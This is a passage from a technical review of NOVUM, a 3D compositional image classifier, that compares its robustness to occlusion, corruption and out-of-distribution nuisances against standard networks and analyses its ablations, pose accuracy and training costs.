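The class score doesn't depend on which cell matched which Gaussian, or on whether the matches fit any possible view of the box. Shuffling the cells of the feature map would leave every class's score unchanged. Pham and colleagues compare the procedure to a "bag-of-words" method, which classifies a document by its words, regardless of their order. Several cells can also match the same Gaussian, so a pile of tyres might score well as a car.

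Global average pooling also ignores position, but a pooling head averages the features before it scores them, while NOVUM first matches each cell to a part and then adds up the matches. CompositionalNets also match parts cell by cell, but they check where in the image each part lies. They therefore use more geometry than NOVUM when classifying an image, even though their part layouts are two-dimensional.

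NOVUM has an advantage on views that fit none of a CompositionalNet's layouts, such as a bus seen from a bridge. It can match the roof to roof Gaussians and the windows to window Gaussians without a layout in which they appear together, as long as some training photographs showed the roof, even if only at a slant.

The geometry of the box affects classification only through training. Training uses the pose labels to project the same Gaussian onto photographs taken from different angles, so the backbone learns to give the front left wheel a similar feature from the front and from the side. Training on class labels alone does not directly encourage this.

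Estimating the pose does require the arrangement. After choosing a class, NOVUM fits that class's volume to the image by render-and-compare, much as NeMo does. Because the Gaussians have width, each rendered cell blends the features of the Gaussians that cover it and changes smoothly as the volume turns. An error in the pose can't affect the class, which is already fixed. On OOD-CV, NOVUM classifies images correctly far more often than it estimates the pose to within 30°.

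### Results on clean, occluded and corrupted images

Jesslen and colleagues compared NOVUM with ResNet-50, Swin-T, ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16. Each baseline has one head for the class and another for the pose, so the baselines also learned from pose labels. NOVUM uses these labels more densely, because a single pose pairs hundreds of Gaussians with particular cells, while a pose head receives only the angles.

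| | PASCAL3D+ (ID) | Occluded, average | Corrupted, average | OOD-CV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.3% | 72.3% | 78.7% | 51.4% |
| Swin-T | 99.4% | 72.4% | 78.9% | 64.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.4% | 75.8% | 85.6% | 56.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.3% | 74.8% | 87.6% | 59.0% |
| NOVUM | 99.5% | 81.6% | 91.3% | 85.2% |

NOVUM has the highest average on every test. Since all five networks have almost the same accuracy on clean PASCAL3D+, NOVUM's leads on the occluded and corrupted versions are gains in effective robustness. But the clean test is a weak control, because a test this easy could miss differences in how good the classifiers are in general. On its 10,812 images, NOVUM's score corresponds to about 54 errors and ResNet-50's to about 76.

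NOVUM's advantage grows as more of the object is hidden. It scores 97.2% when cut-outs cover 20–40% of the object, 88.3% at 40–60% and 59.2% at 60–80%. ConvNeXt, the best baseline, is 2, 7 and 8 points behind at these levels, and ResNet-50 is 3, 11 and 14 points behind. This fits the matching rule, in which a hidden part provides no evidence but does little harm to the match.

NOVUM still misclassifies two in five images at the heaviest level of occlusion. Some of these may be impossible to recognise. It may misclassify others because the cut-outs change the features of nearby visible parts, or because the animals and plants in the cut-outs don't resemble the stored backgrounds. At the same level, a CompositionalNet beat its VGG-16 backbone by 26 points in the tests on vehicles, while NOVUM beat ResNet-50 by 14. Perhaps knowing where parts belong helps when only a few are visible, but the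 comparison is weak evidence for this because the two tests used different classes and backbones.

The more direct comparison is with RCNet, which has the same kind of backbone and boxes:

| | RCNet | NOVUM |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL3D+ | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| 20–40% covered | 96.1% | 97.2% |
| 40–60% covered | 86.8% | 88.3% |
| 60–80% covered | 59.1% | 59.2% |
| OOD-CV | 86.0% | 85.2% |

NOVUM equals or slightly beats RCNet on everything except OOD-CV, where it is less than a point behind. RCNet's many wrong poses already suggested that good classification doesn't require a close fit. NOVUM's results strongly support this, since it chooses the class without first fitting a pose. However, NOVUM was also trained with a stricter loss, which could have offset some accuracy lost by skipping the fit.

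### Results on real photographs

OOD-CV is where NOVUM has its largest lead. The table gives accuracy for each nuisance.

| | Context | Pose | Shape | Texture | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.1% | 61.2% | 55.2% | 48.3% | 47.3% |
| Swin-T | 63.0% | 71.4% | 65.9% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 53.6% | 61.2% | 60.8% | 57.2% | 47.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.8% | 67.3% | 61.0% | 54.7% | 54.5% |
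| NOVUM | 85.3% | 88.1% | 83.6% | 90.1% | 82.8% |

(NOVUM's five scores average 86.0%, slightly more than the 85.2% in the paper. The baselines' published averages match their scores.)

NOVUM's lead over Swin-T, the best baseline, is smallest for unfamiliar poses (17 points) and shapes (18), and larger for unfamiliar contexts (22), weather (23) and textures (29). Its leads over ResNet-50 are also smallest on pose and shape and largest on texture, although the lead on context is bigger than the lead on weather. This is surprising because one would expect a 3D model to help most with unfamiliar poses and shapes, as NeMo did in pose estimation.

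The training seems to explain NOVUM's lead on unfamiliar textures better than the shape of the box does. Every photograph of a bus pulls the feature at a given spot towards the same stored average, whatever the bus's paint, so training strongly favours backbone features that don't depend on surface appearance. The lead on unfamiliar contexts is consistent with the separation of object features from background features. Neither effect obviously requires three dimensions, although NOVUM uses the box to decide which cells to pair.

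The samples are large enough to take the pattern fairly seriously. Pham and colleagues count 2,632 OOD photographs in OOD-CV, of which 8% have an unfamiliar pose, 15% an unusual shape, 22% an unusual texture, 25% an unusual context and 30% bad weather. The pose category has only about 210 images, so its score is uncertain by 4 or 5 points either way. That uncertainty could explain the difference between the leads on pose and context, but probably not the 12-point difference between the leads on pose and texture.

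The size of NOVUM's lead is less certain than the lead itself. ResNet-50's score of 51.4% is far below the 74.2% in the original OOD-CV tests, and results from Pham and colleagues suggest that the lower score is unusual. They tested five other classifiers with a ResNet-50 backbone and no 3D model. Four are prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with typical patches learned in training. The fifth, LF-CBM, classifies images using a list of named concepts, which it learns with help from CLIP.

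On occluded PASCAL3D+, these five classifiers scored between 60.5% and 73.8%, so Jesslen and colleagues' plain ResNet-50, with 72.3%, would rank second among them. On OOD-CV, the five scored between 60.0% and 73.5%, and the plain ResNet-50 scored almost 9 points below the lowest of them. None of the five was designed for robustness to these nuisances. Differences in training data or image preparation could explain part of the gap, but NOVUM's 34-point lead over ResNet-50 on OOD-CV is probably not a fair measure of what NOVUM adds.

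NOVUM leads the original ResNet-50 score by 11 points. It leads LF-CBM by about 8, using the 81.3% that Pham and colleagues report for NOVUM on OOD-CV. They obtained this lower figure in a later evaluation with the PASCAL3D+ weights that Jesslen and colleagues released, which gave nearly the same accuracy as the original paper on clean and occluded images. A lead of around 10 points over a well-trained network with the same backbone is still considerable, and larger than any gain from augmentation in the OOD-CV papers.

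### Results by type of corruption

On corrupted images, NOVUM's strong average conceals large differences. The table leaves out Swin-T, which is never the best of the five.

| Corruption | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | ViT-B/16 | NOVUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 67.6% | 70.1% | 64.5% | 90.5% |
| Glass blur | 41.4% | 58.7% | 78.1% | 65.7% |
| Motion blur | 73.5% | 76.5% | 80.3% | 86.4% |
| Zoom blur | 87.5% | 90.0% | 88.2% | 84.2% |
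| Snow | 84.4% | 92.3% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Frost | 84.3% | 92.9% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| Fog | 93.9% | 98.5% | 90.5% | 98.4% |
| Brightness | 98.0% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Contrast | 90.0% | 98.4% | 85.1% | 97.1% |
| Elastic transform | 46.4% | 67.6% | 84.8% | 97.2% |
| Pixelation | 82.1% | 84.2% | 96.9% | 97.1% |
| JPEG compression | 95.5% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

Jesslen and colleagues' claim that NOVUM significantly outperforms all baselines on this test is true of the average, but NOVUM is best on only four of the 12 corruptions (defocus blur, motion blur, the elastic transform and pixelation), and its lead on pixelation is 0.2 points. It is 12 points behind ViT-B/16 on glass blur, does worse than even ResNet-50 on zoom blur, and trails three of the four baselines on frost. Many of its other shortfalls, such as those on fog and JPEG compression, are too small to matter.

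Most of NOVUM's lead over ViT-B/16 comes from two corruptions, defocus blur, where it is 26 points ahead, and the elastic transform, where it is 12 points ahead. Without those two, NOVUM averages 90.6% and ViT-B/16 averages 90.2%. The comparison with ResNet-50 is better evidence for the method because NOVUM uses the same type of backbone. NOVUM outperforms ResNet-50 on 11 of the 12 corruptions, often by a wide margin.

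The matching rule may explain why NOVUM performs so well on the elastic transform. A patch that has moved can still match its Gaussian, because the score doesn't depend on the patch's position. Glass blur damages the patches themselves, and matching patches individually can't make up for that. Zoom blur, which smears the image outwards from the centre, could do similar damage. But patch damage doesn't explain why NOVUM outperforms every baseline on defocus blur, which also removes fine detail.

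## Which ingredient produces the gain in robustness

NOVUM differs from an ordinary ResNet-50 in several ways that could make it more robust. It uses a 3D shape during training, stores many local features for each class, models the background and trains with a contrastive loss. It also works on a finer grid of features, and in some comparisons it used larger images than the other models or was trained on different photographs. Jesslen and colleagues attribute the gain to the 3D compositional structure. Their ablations, which retrain the model with one ingredient removed or replaced, give evidence that the many local features and the background model help, but almost none that the 3D shape does.

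### Removing local features and the background model

The table compares three reduced versions of NOVUM with the full model and with ResNet-50.

| | No occlusion | 20–40% covered | 40–60% covered | 60–80% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per class, no background model | 93.2% | 90.3% | 80.4% | 44.0% |
| Box, no background model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 85.7% | 53.0% |
| Sphere, with background model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 87.9% | 59.0% |
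| Box, with background model (full NOVUM) | 99.5% | 97.2% | 88.3% | 59.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.3% | 93.8% | 77.8% | 45.2% |

The one-feature version stores only one vector for each of the 12 classes. Training picks cells on the object at random and pulls their features towards the vector for that class, so training doesn't need a shape or a pose. At the heaviest occlusion, this version scores 15 points below full NOVUM. Jesslen and colleagues take this gap as evidence that geometry matters during training.

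The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of 3D geometry, because the one-feature version also lacks the background model. Comparing it with the box version without a background model gives a difference of 9 points. That difference can't be attributed to geometry alone either. Going from 12 vectors to about 13,000 adds a 3D arrangement, but it also lets the model store a bus's wheel, window and roof separately, which a model without 3D structure could also do.

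The background model accounts for the other 6 points. Its contribution grows with occlusion, from 0.2 points on clean images to 2.6 when cut-outs cover 40–60% of the object and 6.2 at the heaviest level. Without it, NOVUM's lead at that level over ConvNeXt, the best ordinary network, would shrink from 8 points to 2. Most of that lead therefore depends on a component that doesn't involve 3D.

It is less clear whether the background features help during training or when the model scores a new image. Jesslen and colleagues say that the background features spread the object features further apart in training. Pham and colleagues later reported the same 59.2% at the heaviest occlusion with a scoring formula that omits the background term, which fits this explanation. If their code follows the formula, nearly all the benefit of the background features comes through training.

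The one-feature version is also surprisingly robust to occlusion. It is 6 points worse than ResNet-50 on clean images, but nearly 3 points better at 40–60% occlusion and only 1 point worse at 60–80%. Something other than 3D shape, separate parts or a background model must therefore contribute to its robustness. It could be the contrastive loss, the finer grid, or comparing each cell with the stored features before combining the results.

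Jesslen and colleagues ran these ablations only on PASCAL3D+ and its occluded version, because of limited computing resources. They say they have no reason to expect different results elsewhere. But NOVUM's largest leads are on OOD-CV's real photographs, especially those with unfamiliar textures and contexts, and pasted cut-outs don't test either well. One would expect the background model to help with unfamiliar contexts, for example, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

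### How many features a class needs

Pham and colleagues tested an intermediate number of features per class, between one and a thousand. Their classifier, CAVE, starts from a trained model of NOVUM's type, groups each class's Gaussian features into 20 clusters, and keeps only the average of each cluster. It then matches every cell of the image to these averages.

When CAVE and the dense model both use an ellipsoid as the shape and learn from annotated poses, discarding 98% of the stored features does not reduce accuracy. Both score 99.4% on clean images. At the heaviest occlusion, CAVE scores 59.3% and the dense model 58.9%, and on OOD-CV they score 84.0% and 82.4%. Pham and colleagues tried between 5 and 90 features per class and found that accuracy levels off at around 20.

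Representing a class therefore seems to require a modest set of distinct parts rather than a densely covered surface. However, the clustering happens after training with all of the roughly 1,000 Gaussians, so a model with only 20 features from the start might do worse.

### Boxes, spheres and detailed shapes

In Jesslen and colleagues' ablation, NOVUM with a sphere scored within half a point of NOVUM with a box at every level of occlusion. If an accurate 3D shape made NOVUM robust, the sphere should have scored worse than the box, and a detailed model should score better. Pham and colleagues extended the comparison to ellipsoids and to CAD models, which are detailed computer models of a typical member of each class, such as a bicycle with its frame and wheels. They also tested the shapes on OOD-CV and on ImageNet3D, which adds pose labels to ImageNet photographs of nearly 200 kinds of object.

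| Shape | NOVUM, ImageNet3D (ID) | NOVUM, 60–80% covered | NOVUM, OOD-CV | CAVE, 60–80% covered | CAVE, OOD-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 85.8% | 57.9% | 81.6% | 56.5% | 79.8% |
| Box | 88.3% | 59.2% | 81.3% | 54.7% | 82.2% |
| Ellipsoid | 88.6% | 58.9% | 82.4% | 59.3% | 84.0% |
| CAD model | 87.7% | 58.6% | 83.3% | 59.0% | 83.5% |

NOVUM's results with the four shapes differ by at most 1.3 points under heavy occlusion and 2 points on OOD-CV. The CAD model does slightly worse than the box under heavy occlusion and slightly better on OOD-CV. The only noticeable drop is with the sphere on ImageNet3D. Shape matters more to CAVE, where it changes results by up to 5 points. Pham and colleagues suggest that a dense covering of Gaussians makes an accurate surface unnecessary, whereas a model with only 20 features per class has less redundancy.

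The shape does matter for estimating pose. The sphere and the box perform similarly on clean images, but when objects are heavily occluded, the sphere estimates pose to within 30° for 40.1% of them and the box for 52.7%. The two models differ by only 0.2 points in classification at that level of occlusion.

These results rule out accurate shape as the main source of NOVUM's robustness, but 3D information could still contribute. During training, the program has to match each part of an object, such as a car's front left wheel, to roughly the same spot on the shape's surface in every photograph. A sphere turned to the annotated pose allows this about as well as a box. All four versions use the same pose labels, so they all link views of the same part, and comparing them can't measure how much that link contributes.

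### The contrast between classes

NOVUM's loss pushes each feature away from the features of other classes and those of other parts of the same object. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects in *Scaling 3D Compositional Models for Robust Classification and Pose Estimation*. They trained a model of the same family on 188 ImageNet3D classes and tested it on ordinary photographs from the same source.

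| Features contrasted with | Classification accuracy | Pose accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Other parts of the same object only | 17.8% | 56.7% |
| Other classes only | 90.1% | 1.3% |
| Both | 93.5% | 57.6% |

The contrast between classes provides nearly all the classification accuracy, and the contrast within an object provides nearly all the pose accuracy. When the loss compares only classes, it doesn't require the front of a bus to have different features from the back. Pose accuracy in this version is 1.3%, which suggests that the features of each class become almost identical, leaving close to one feature per class. This version still classifies nine in ten images correctly, and separating the features of different parts adds 3.4 points to classification accuracy.

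This agrees with NeMo's failure as a classifier, since its training included no contrast between classes.

But Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of each loss only on in-distribution images, so the table shows how each loss affects accuracy but not robustness. Distinct parts may well matter more when most of the object is hidden. In NOVUM's ablation, the one-feature version scored 6 points lower than the box without a background model on clean images and 9 points lower at the heaviest occlusion. The absolute scores are also uncertain, because another table in the same supplement gives the classification accuracy over all classes as 88.2% instead of 93.5%, with the same pose accuracy of 57.6%.

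### The right class with the wrong pose

NOVUM's pose estimates are another way to check what its features represent. The table shows the share of images with a pose error below 30°.

| | PASCAL3D+ | Occluded, average | Corrupted, average | OOD-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.2% | 53.8% | 33.9% | 51.8% |
| NeMo | 86.1% | 62.2% | 48.0% | 51.6% |
| NOVUM | 88.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% | 52.9% |

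NOVUM is slightly better than NeMo throughout and clearly better than ResNet-50 on occluded and corrupted images. Its true margin may be larger, since other tables in the same paper give it 90.1% on PASCAL3D+ and about 69% on occluded images. NOVUM and ResNet-50 are almost level here on OOD-CV, even though NOVUM is much better at classifying those images.

The breakdown of OOD-CV is stranger. For comparison, the next table includes RCNet, Jesslen and colleagues' earlier model.

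| | Context | Pose | Shape | Texture | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOVUM, correct class | 85.3% | 88.1% | 83.6% | 90.1% | 82.8% |
| NOVUM, pose within 30° | 54.9% | 24.8% | 54.6% | 61.5% | 55.3% |
| RCNet, pose within 30° | 54.3% | 38.0% | 53.5% | 60.5% | 57.3% |
| ResNet-50, pose within 30° | 57.8% | 34.5% | 50.5% | 61.5% | 60.0% |

On objects in unusual poses, NOVUM classifies 88.1% of images correctly but estimates the pose to within 30° on only 24.8%. It therefore gets the class right and the pose wrong on at least 63% of these images. An ordinary ResNet-50 with no 3D model estimates the pose correctly more often.

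The table above takes ResNet-50's scores from the 2023 version of the NOVUM paper because several numbers in the ResNet-50 row of NOVUM's supplement appear to be in the wrong columns. The supplement lists 53.8% for the heaviest occlusion, which is exactly the average of the 2023 scores for the three occlusion levels. On unusual poses, NOVUM does worse than ResNet-50 whether the comparison uses the 2023 score or the supplement's 50.5%, but this category has only about 210 images, and the smaller of the two gaps is about 20 images.

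This is hard to reconcile with the idea that NOVUM recognises an unfamiliar view of a bus by identifying its parts in 3D. Every correct match links a place in the image to a known spot on the box, so a few dozen correct matches spread over the object would be enough to work out which way the bus is facing. If the pose is wrong three times in four, many cells probably match the wrong part of the right class. For example, a cell on the roof might match a side panel of the bus box, which is enough to classify the image as a bus.

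The fitting procedure could also be the problem. Its 144 starting poses include only four elevations, so all of them may be far from a steep view from above. But RCNet starts from the same number of poses, and its pose accuracy is 13 points higher. It classifies the same images with 88.2% accuracy, no better than NOVUM, so the more accurate poses didn't improve classification.

Jesslen and colleagues describe NOVUM's predictions as consistent across the two tasks because images with a correct pose nearly always have a correct class. This is true on PASCAL3D+, where 90.1% of images have a correct pose and 89.8% have both a correct pose and a correct class. On OOD-CV, a correct class does not reliably come with a correct pose, as the gap between the two rows shows.

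### 3D as a training signal

3D representations may help mainly during training, by linking views of the same part. This would explain why the choice of shape matters so little and why NOVUM can classify as well as RCNet without using geometry.

One way to test the idea is to make the links between views less accurate. Pham and colleagues did this when they replaced the annotated training poses with estimates from Orient-Anything, a pretrained network that predicts an object's orientation from a single image. They wanted to avoid needing pose labels, but the experiment also shows how much the accuracy of the links matters.

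| Training poses for NOVUM | PASCAL3D+ | Occluded, average | OOD-CV | ImageNet3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated | 99.5% | 81.7% | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| Estimated | 98.4% | 77.3% | 79.7% | 85.7% |

Accuracy falls most on occluded images, by 4.4 points, so accurate links seem to contribute to robustness. But part of that drop may reflect a generally worse classifier, since the number of errors on clean images also triples.

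The ImageNet3D column is more surprising because classification accuracy fell by less than 3 points despite much less accurate orientation estimates. Orient-Anything's horizontal angle was within 30° of the annotation for 94% of the PASCAL3D+ training photographs but only 48% of those in ImageNet3D, so training linked many features to the wrong part of the object in about half the ImageNet3D photographs. The links can therefore be very rough without much loss of accuracy, at least in-distribution.

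Pham and colleagues did not find that classes with worse pose estimates had much lower accuracy. The estimates were off by an average of 27° for boats and 7° for buses, yet at the heaviest occlusion, CAVE trained on these estimates classified 41% of the boats correctly and only 21% of the buses. They suggest that a reversed pose does little harm for a boat with similar ends, because a feature learned at one end can match the other without changing the class.

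If the links between views were the main benefit, a model of this type should do well on unfamiliar poses. NOVUM does in its own paper. But CAVE, when trained on estimated poses, did worse on unfamiliar poses than on any of the other four nuisances. It scored 72.8%, compared with 77.6% on weather and 81% to 83% on the other three. Its results ranged from 93% for motorbikes to 22% for buses, although some classes have only a few images. The poor pose estimates in training or the different set of training photographs could explain these results.

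A more decisive test would assign a random pose to each training photograph. The model would keep its thousand features per class, its background store and its loss, but the same part of an object would no longer be matched to the same point on the 3D shape. If the model remained as robust, the 3D structure would contribute little to its robustness.

### Training data and image size

NOVUM scored 85.2% on OOD-CV in Jesslen and colleagues' original paper but 81.3% in Pham and colleagues' tests, most likely because the training data differed. Jesslen and colleagues gave their baselines 10 outputs for OOD-CV, one per class, and 12 for PASCAL3D+, which implies that they trained separately for each benchmark. Pham and colleagues tested models trained on PASCAL3D+, so their version of NOVUM could also wrongly answer "bottle" or "television monitor", two classes that OOD-CV doesn't include.

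The lower score is therefore not a failed replication, but it also doesn't cleanly measure robustness to unfamiliar poses and shapes. A model trained on all of PASCAL3D+ may have seen some of the poses and shapes that OOD-CV's training set leaves out.

The baselines' scores on OOD-CV changed more than NOVUM's between the first version of Jesslen and colleagues' paper and the published one. ResNet-50 fell from 57.2% to 51.4% and Swin-T rose from 60.8% to 64.2%, and neither version explains why. Both networks were trained with standard augmentation, including shifts, rotations and flips, so the comparison wasn't careless. But small leads on this benchmark are hard to trust when scores for the same baseline differ by several points.

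Image size is a more serious problem in Pham and colleagues' comparison. NOVUM and CAVE received images of 640 by 800 pixels, while LF-CBM and at least three of the four prototype networks received images of 224 by 224, with a tenth as many pixels. A standard ResNet-50 backbone turns the smaller image into a grid of 49 cells, whereas NOVUM's grid has 8,000. If a dog hides most of a bus, the visible wheel might fill a hundred cells in NOVUM's grid, but in the smaller grid it might share a single cell with the dog. Resolution therefore contributes an unknown amount to NOVUM's 8-point lead over LF-CBM on OOD-CV.

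Jesslen and colleagues don't give the image size for their baselines, but the operation counts they list give some indication of it. A ResNet-50 needs about 8 billion operations for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 84 billion at 640 by 800. They list 84.5 billion, so ResNet-50 probably received full-sized images, as did ConvNeXt by the same reasoning. The 22.6 billion operations listed for ViT-B/16 are far too few for an image that large, so NOVUM's lead over it may be partly due to resolution. NOVUM's lead over ResNet-50 probably has nothing to do with input size.

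Even when both are given the same image, NOVUM's grid has 16 times as many cells as ResNet-50's. NOVUM's two extra layers also bring in features from earlier in the network, which keep finer detail. The ablations don't remove these layers, so they can't measure how much of the gain depends on the layers.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares NOVUM with a dense part-matching model that works purely in two dimensions, which would best isolate the effect of 3D. The two models would share a backbone, image size, training photographs, background store, contrast between classes and number of features per class. The 2D model would differ only in grouping cells during training by their appearance, as a CompositionalNet does when it builds its dictionary, instead of by projecting a shape in the annotated pose.

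Comparing CAVE with the prototype networks in Pham and colleagues' tests comes closest to isolating the effect of its 3D model, since those networks match patches without one. The best of them, MGProto, averaged 73.8% under occlusion and scored 72.3% on OOD-CV, compared with 81.3% and 84.0% for CAVE with annotated poses. The 3D model could account for these gaps of about 8 and 12 points, but CAVE also uses a different loss, treats the background differently and has a finer grid. MGProto was 2 points worse even on clean images, so part of each gap may be unrelated to robustness.

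The ablations also come from a small group of researchers. Jesslen, Kortylewski, Zhang and Yuille all worked on both NOVUM and Yuan and colleagues' study, and Jesslen and Kortylewski also worked on CAVE. The studies share an architecture and many settings, and Pham and colleagues reused NOVUM's released weights, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same results from a group that had built its own version. The overlap is no reason to doubt the numbers, several of which count against the importance of 3D shape.

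## Speed, pose labels and the number of classes

Once trained, NOVUM classifies an image nearly as fast as an ordinary network. Training it takes more computing time than training an ordinary network and requires a pose label for every photograph. Researchers have collected these labels for only about 200 kinds of object.

### Running time and memory

Jesslen and colleagues timed the models on a single RTX 3090, a high-end gaming graphics card. Parameters are the learned numbers a model stores. The table gives two operation counts for NOVUM, the first for classification and the second for pose estimation.

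| | Parameters | Operations per image | Time to classify | Time to estimate pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84 million | 84.5 billion | 0.01 s | 0.01 s |
| Swin-T | 28 million | 60.8 billion | 0.01 s | 0.01 s |
| ConvNeXt | 30 million | 91.1 billion | 0.01 s | 0.01 s |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 22.6 billion | 0.01 s | 0.01 s |
| NeMo | 996 million | 3,619 billion | – | 0.41 s |
| NOVUM | 83 million | 98 or 302 billion | 0.02 s | 0.21 s |

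NOVUM classifies about 50 images a second, which is fast enough for live video. The paper's main text gives 0.01 seconds per image, but that figure seems to cover only feature matching, not the backbone. Estimating the pose takes ten times as long as classification because the program has to render the object volume repeatedly.

Most of the extra time goes into refining the pose. If the program stops after comparing the image with its 144 starting poses, it takes only 0.04 seconds. Stopping there lowers the share of estimated poses within 30° of the truth by 4 percentage points, to 84.3%, on clean images, and by 15 points, to 34.2%, on the corrupted images that the model is meant to handle.

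The table's parameter and operation counts overstate NOVUM's advantage over NeMo when the object's class is already known. NeMo's counts are both exactly 12 times NOVUM's because they include a separate model for each of the 12 classes in PASCAL3D+, and NeMo needs all 12 only when the class is unknown. The timings seem to cover a single known class, for which NOVUM is about twice as fast, mainly because it takes 30 fitting steps and NeMo takes 300. To classify an image, NeMo would have to fit all 12 models, which would take about 5 seconds at 0.41 seconds each.

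The figure of 84 million parameters listed for ResNet-50 looks wrong, since the standard network has about 26 million. If that figure is wrong, NOVUM is roughly three times the size of the network it is built on, though still no larger than ViT-B/16.

The amount of computation NOVUM needs also depends on the number of classes. With 12 classes, it compares 8,000 cells with about 13,200 Gaussian features of 128 numbers each. This takes 13.5 billion multiplications, which equals the difference between its operation count for classification and ResNet-50's. The matching computation grows in proportion to the number of classes, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require about 1.1 trillion multiplications, about 13 times the backbone's computation. Grouping each class's features into 20 clusters, as Pham and colleagues do, would reduce this to about 20 billion. Running time therefore needn't prevent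 this type of model from handling many classes.

### Training on more classes

Training NOVUM on the 12 classes of PASCAL3D+ took about 20 hours on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. In *ImageNet3D*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained both ordinary and 3D-structured networks on 189 classes. The ordinary networks took less than a day on one A5000 workstation card, while the 3D-structured networks took about two days on eight, at least 16 times as much computing.

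The contrast between classes is the part of training that grows fastest. Suppose there are Y classes with K stored features each. If training compares every feature with every feature of every other class, the number of comparisons is

N = K² Y (Y − 1)

With K = 1,100, this gives about 160 million comparisons for 12 classes and 43 billion for 188. The number grows with the square of Y because each extra class adds training images and also adds wrong candidates for every training image.

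*Scaling 3D Compositional Models for Robust Classification and Pose Estimation* describes this quadratic growth as the main obstacle to using hundreds of classes. Yuan and colleagues make two changes to the training. The first is to compare each feature with a small random sample of the features from every other class, instead of all of them. A sample of 32 per class was enough in their tests. For 188 classes, this reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of 34, from 43 billion to about 1.2 billion, but the number still grows with the square of Y.

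The second change can slow the growth itself. The method uses a separate set of calibration images to record how often the model mistakes each class for each of the others. Training then drops the contrast between classes the model rarely confuses and strengthens the contrast between classes it often confuses. If the model often confuses each class with only a few others, the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of classes.

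The model most often confused classes of similar objects. On the calibration images, it labelled 55% of jars as pots, 38% of bookshelves as cabinets and 26% of pencils as pens. It also labelled 32% of washing machines as washers. ImageNet3D treats these two as separate classes, though they are hardly different objects, so some of the errors come from the list of classes.

Quadratic growth may not yet be a serious practical problem. Pham and colleagues trained their model with the full contrast on a single H100, a data-centre graphics card, in about 24 hours for PASCAL3D+ and 72 hours for ImageNet3D. ImageNet3D has about 270 times as many pairs of classes, but training took only three times as long, and part of that increase must come from its larger number of photographs. Training time grew so much less than the number of pairs because, by a rough calculation, the contrast needs only about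 15 billion multiplications per image with 189 classes and half the Gaussians visible, far fewer than the backbone needs. At 1,000 classes, the contrast and the backbone would need similar amounts of computation, and Yuan and colleagues' method would save much more than at 189.

### Accuracy with 188 classes

The next table gives Yuan and colleagues' results on ImageNet3D, with and without ten classes of mostly elongated objects. The occluded and corrupted scores are averages over several levels or kinds of damage.

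| | Clean | Occluded | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class, all 188 classes | 88.2% | 38.8% | 57.9% |
| Correct class, elongated objects left out | 89.3% | 39.7% | 58.5% |
| Correct pose, all 188 classes | 57.6% | 29.5% | 45.7% |
| Correct pose, elongated objects left out | 59.3% | 32.8% | 48.3% |

The clean score is almost the same as the 88.3% that Pham and colleagues report for NOVUM with the full contrast on nearly the same classes, so sampling seems to reduce accuracy little or not at all.

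Occlusion lowers accuracy much more here than it did with 12 classes. NOVUM lost 18 points between clean and occluded PASCAL3D+, while this model loses 49. More classes make the task harder for any classifier, because a half-hidden jar must be distinguished from pots, vases and mugs rather than from buses and sofas. Yuan and colleagues report that their model is more robust than both standard networks and earlier neural mesh models, but its accuracy of 38.8% is too low for most practical uses. The very high scores on occluded PASCAL3D+ are therefore a poor guide to performance with a realistic number of classes.

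Ma and colleagues compared 3D models with ordinary networks on clean ImageNet3D images, counting an answer as correct only if both the class and the pose were right. One of their 3D models uses a single sphere as the shape for every class.

| | Class right and pose within 30° | Class right and pose within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.9% | 25.3% |
| Swin-T | 53.2% | 27.4% |
| NOVUM | 56.2% | 21.7% |
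| Sphere for every class | 57.4% | 22.8% |

At the looser limit, NOVUM leads ResNet-50 by 5 points on ImageNet3D, compared with 8 on PASCAL3D+. At the stricter limit, both ordinary networks beat both 3D models, although precise poses were the main advantage of render-and-compare on PASCAL3D+. One likely reason is that ImageNet3D has only about 215 training objects per class, far fewer than PASCAL3D+, so each Gaussian's feature is averaged over less data. The wider range of objects probably matters too. NOVUM leads ResNet-50 by almost 10 points on household items but is slightly behind it on furniture.

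Adding a class later is also difficult, because its features have to fit among those of the existing classes. *iNeMo* (2024) reserves regions of the feature space for future classes. When a new class is added, the method creates a mesh for it and uses a penalty to keep the features of each class within its own region. To avoid forgetting the old classes, it also replays some of their images and trains the new network to reproduce the old network's outputs.

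### Objects that look the same from several angles

A pencil looks almost the same after a quarter turn around its long axis, but its pose label changes. During training, the pose labels therefore assign the same patch of painted wood to one Gaussian in some photographs and to a different Gaussian in others. The contrastive loss penalizes the two Gaussians for having similar features, even though nothing visible distinguishes them.

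Yuan and colleagues found that their model did worse on such objects, including combs, forks, hammers, knives, pens and pencils. Leaving ten of these classes out of the test raised classification accuracy by about 1 point and pose accuracy by 2 to 3 points. If all classes have equal numbers of test images, the clean scores imply that the model classifies about 69% of objects in the ten classes correctly and gets the pose right for only about 27%.

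Symmetry also makes the correct label partly a matter of convention. The two long sides of a plain table look alike, so nobody can tell from a photograph which is the front. Ma and colleagues therefore assumed that every table faces the camera and that every bottle has a horizontal angle of zero. These rules keep the training labels consistent, but they don't cover every case. A pose estimator that follows different rules will get a low score even when its answer is reasonable.

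### The cost of pose labels

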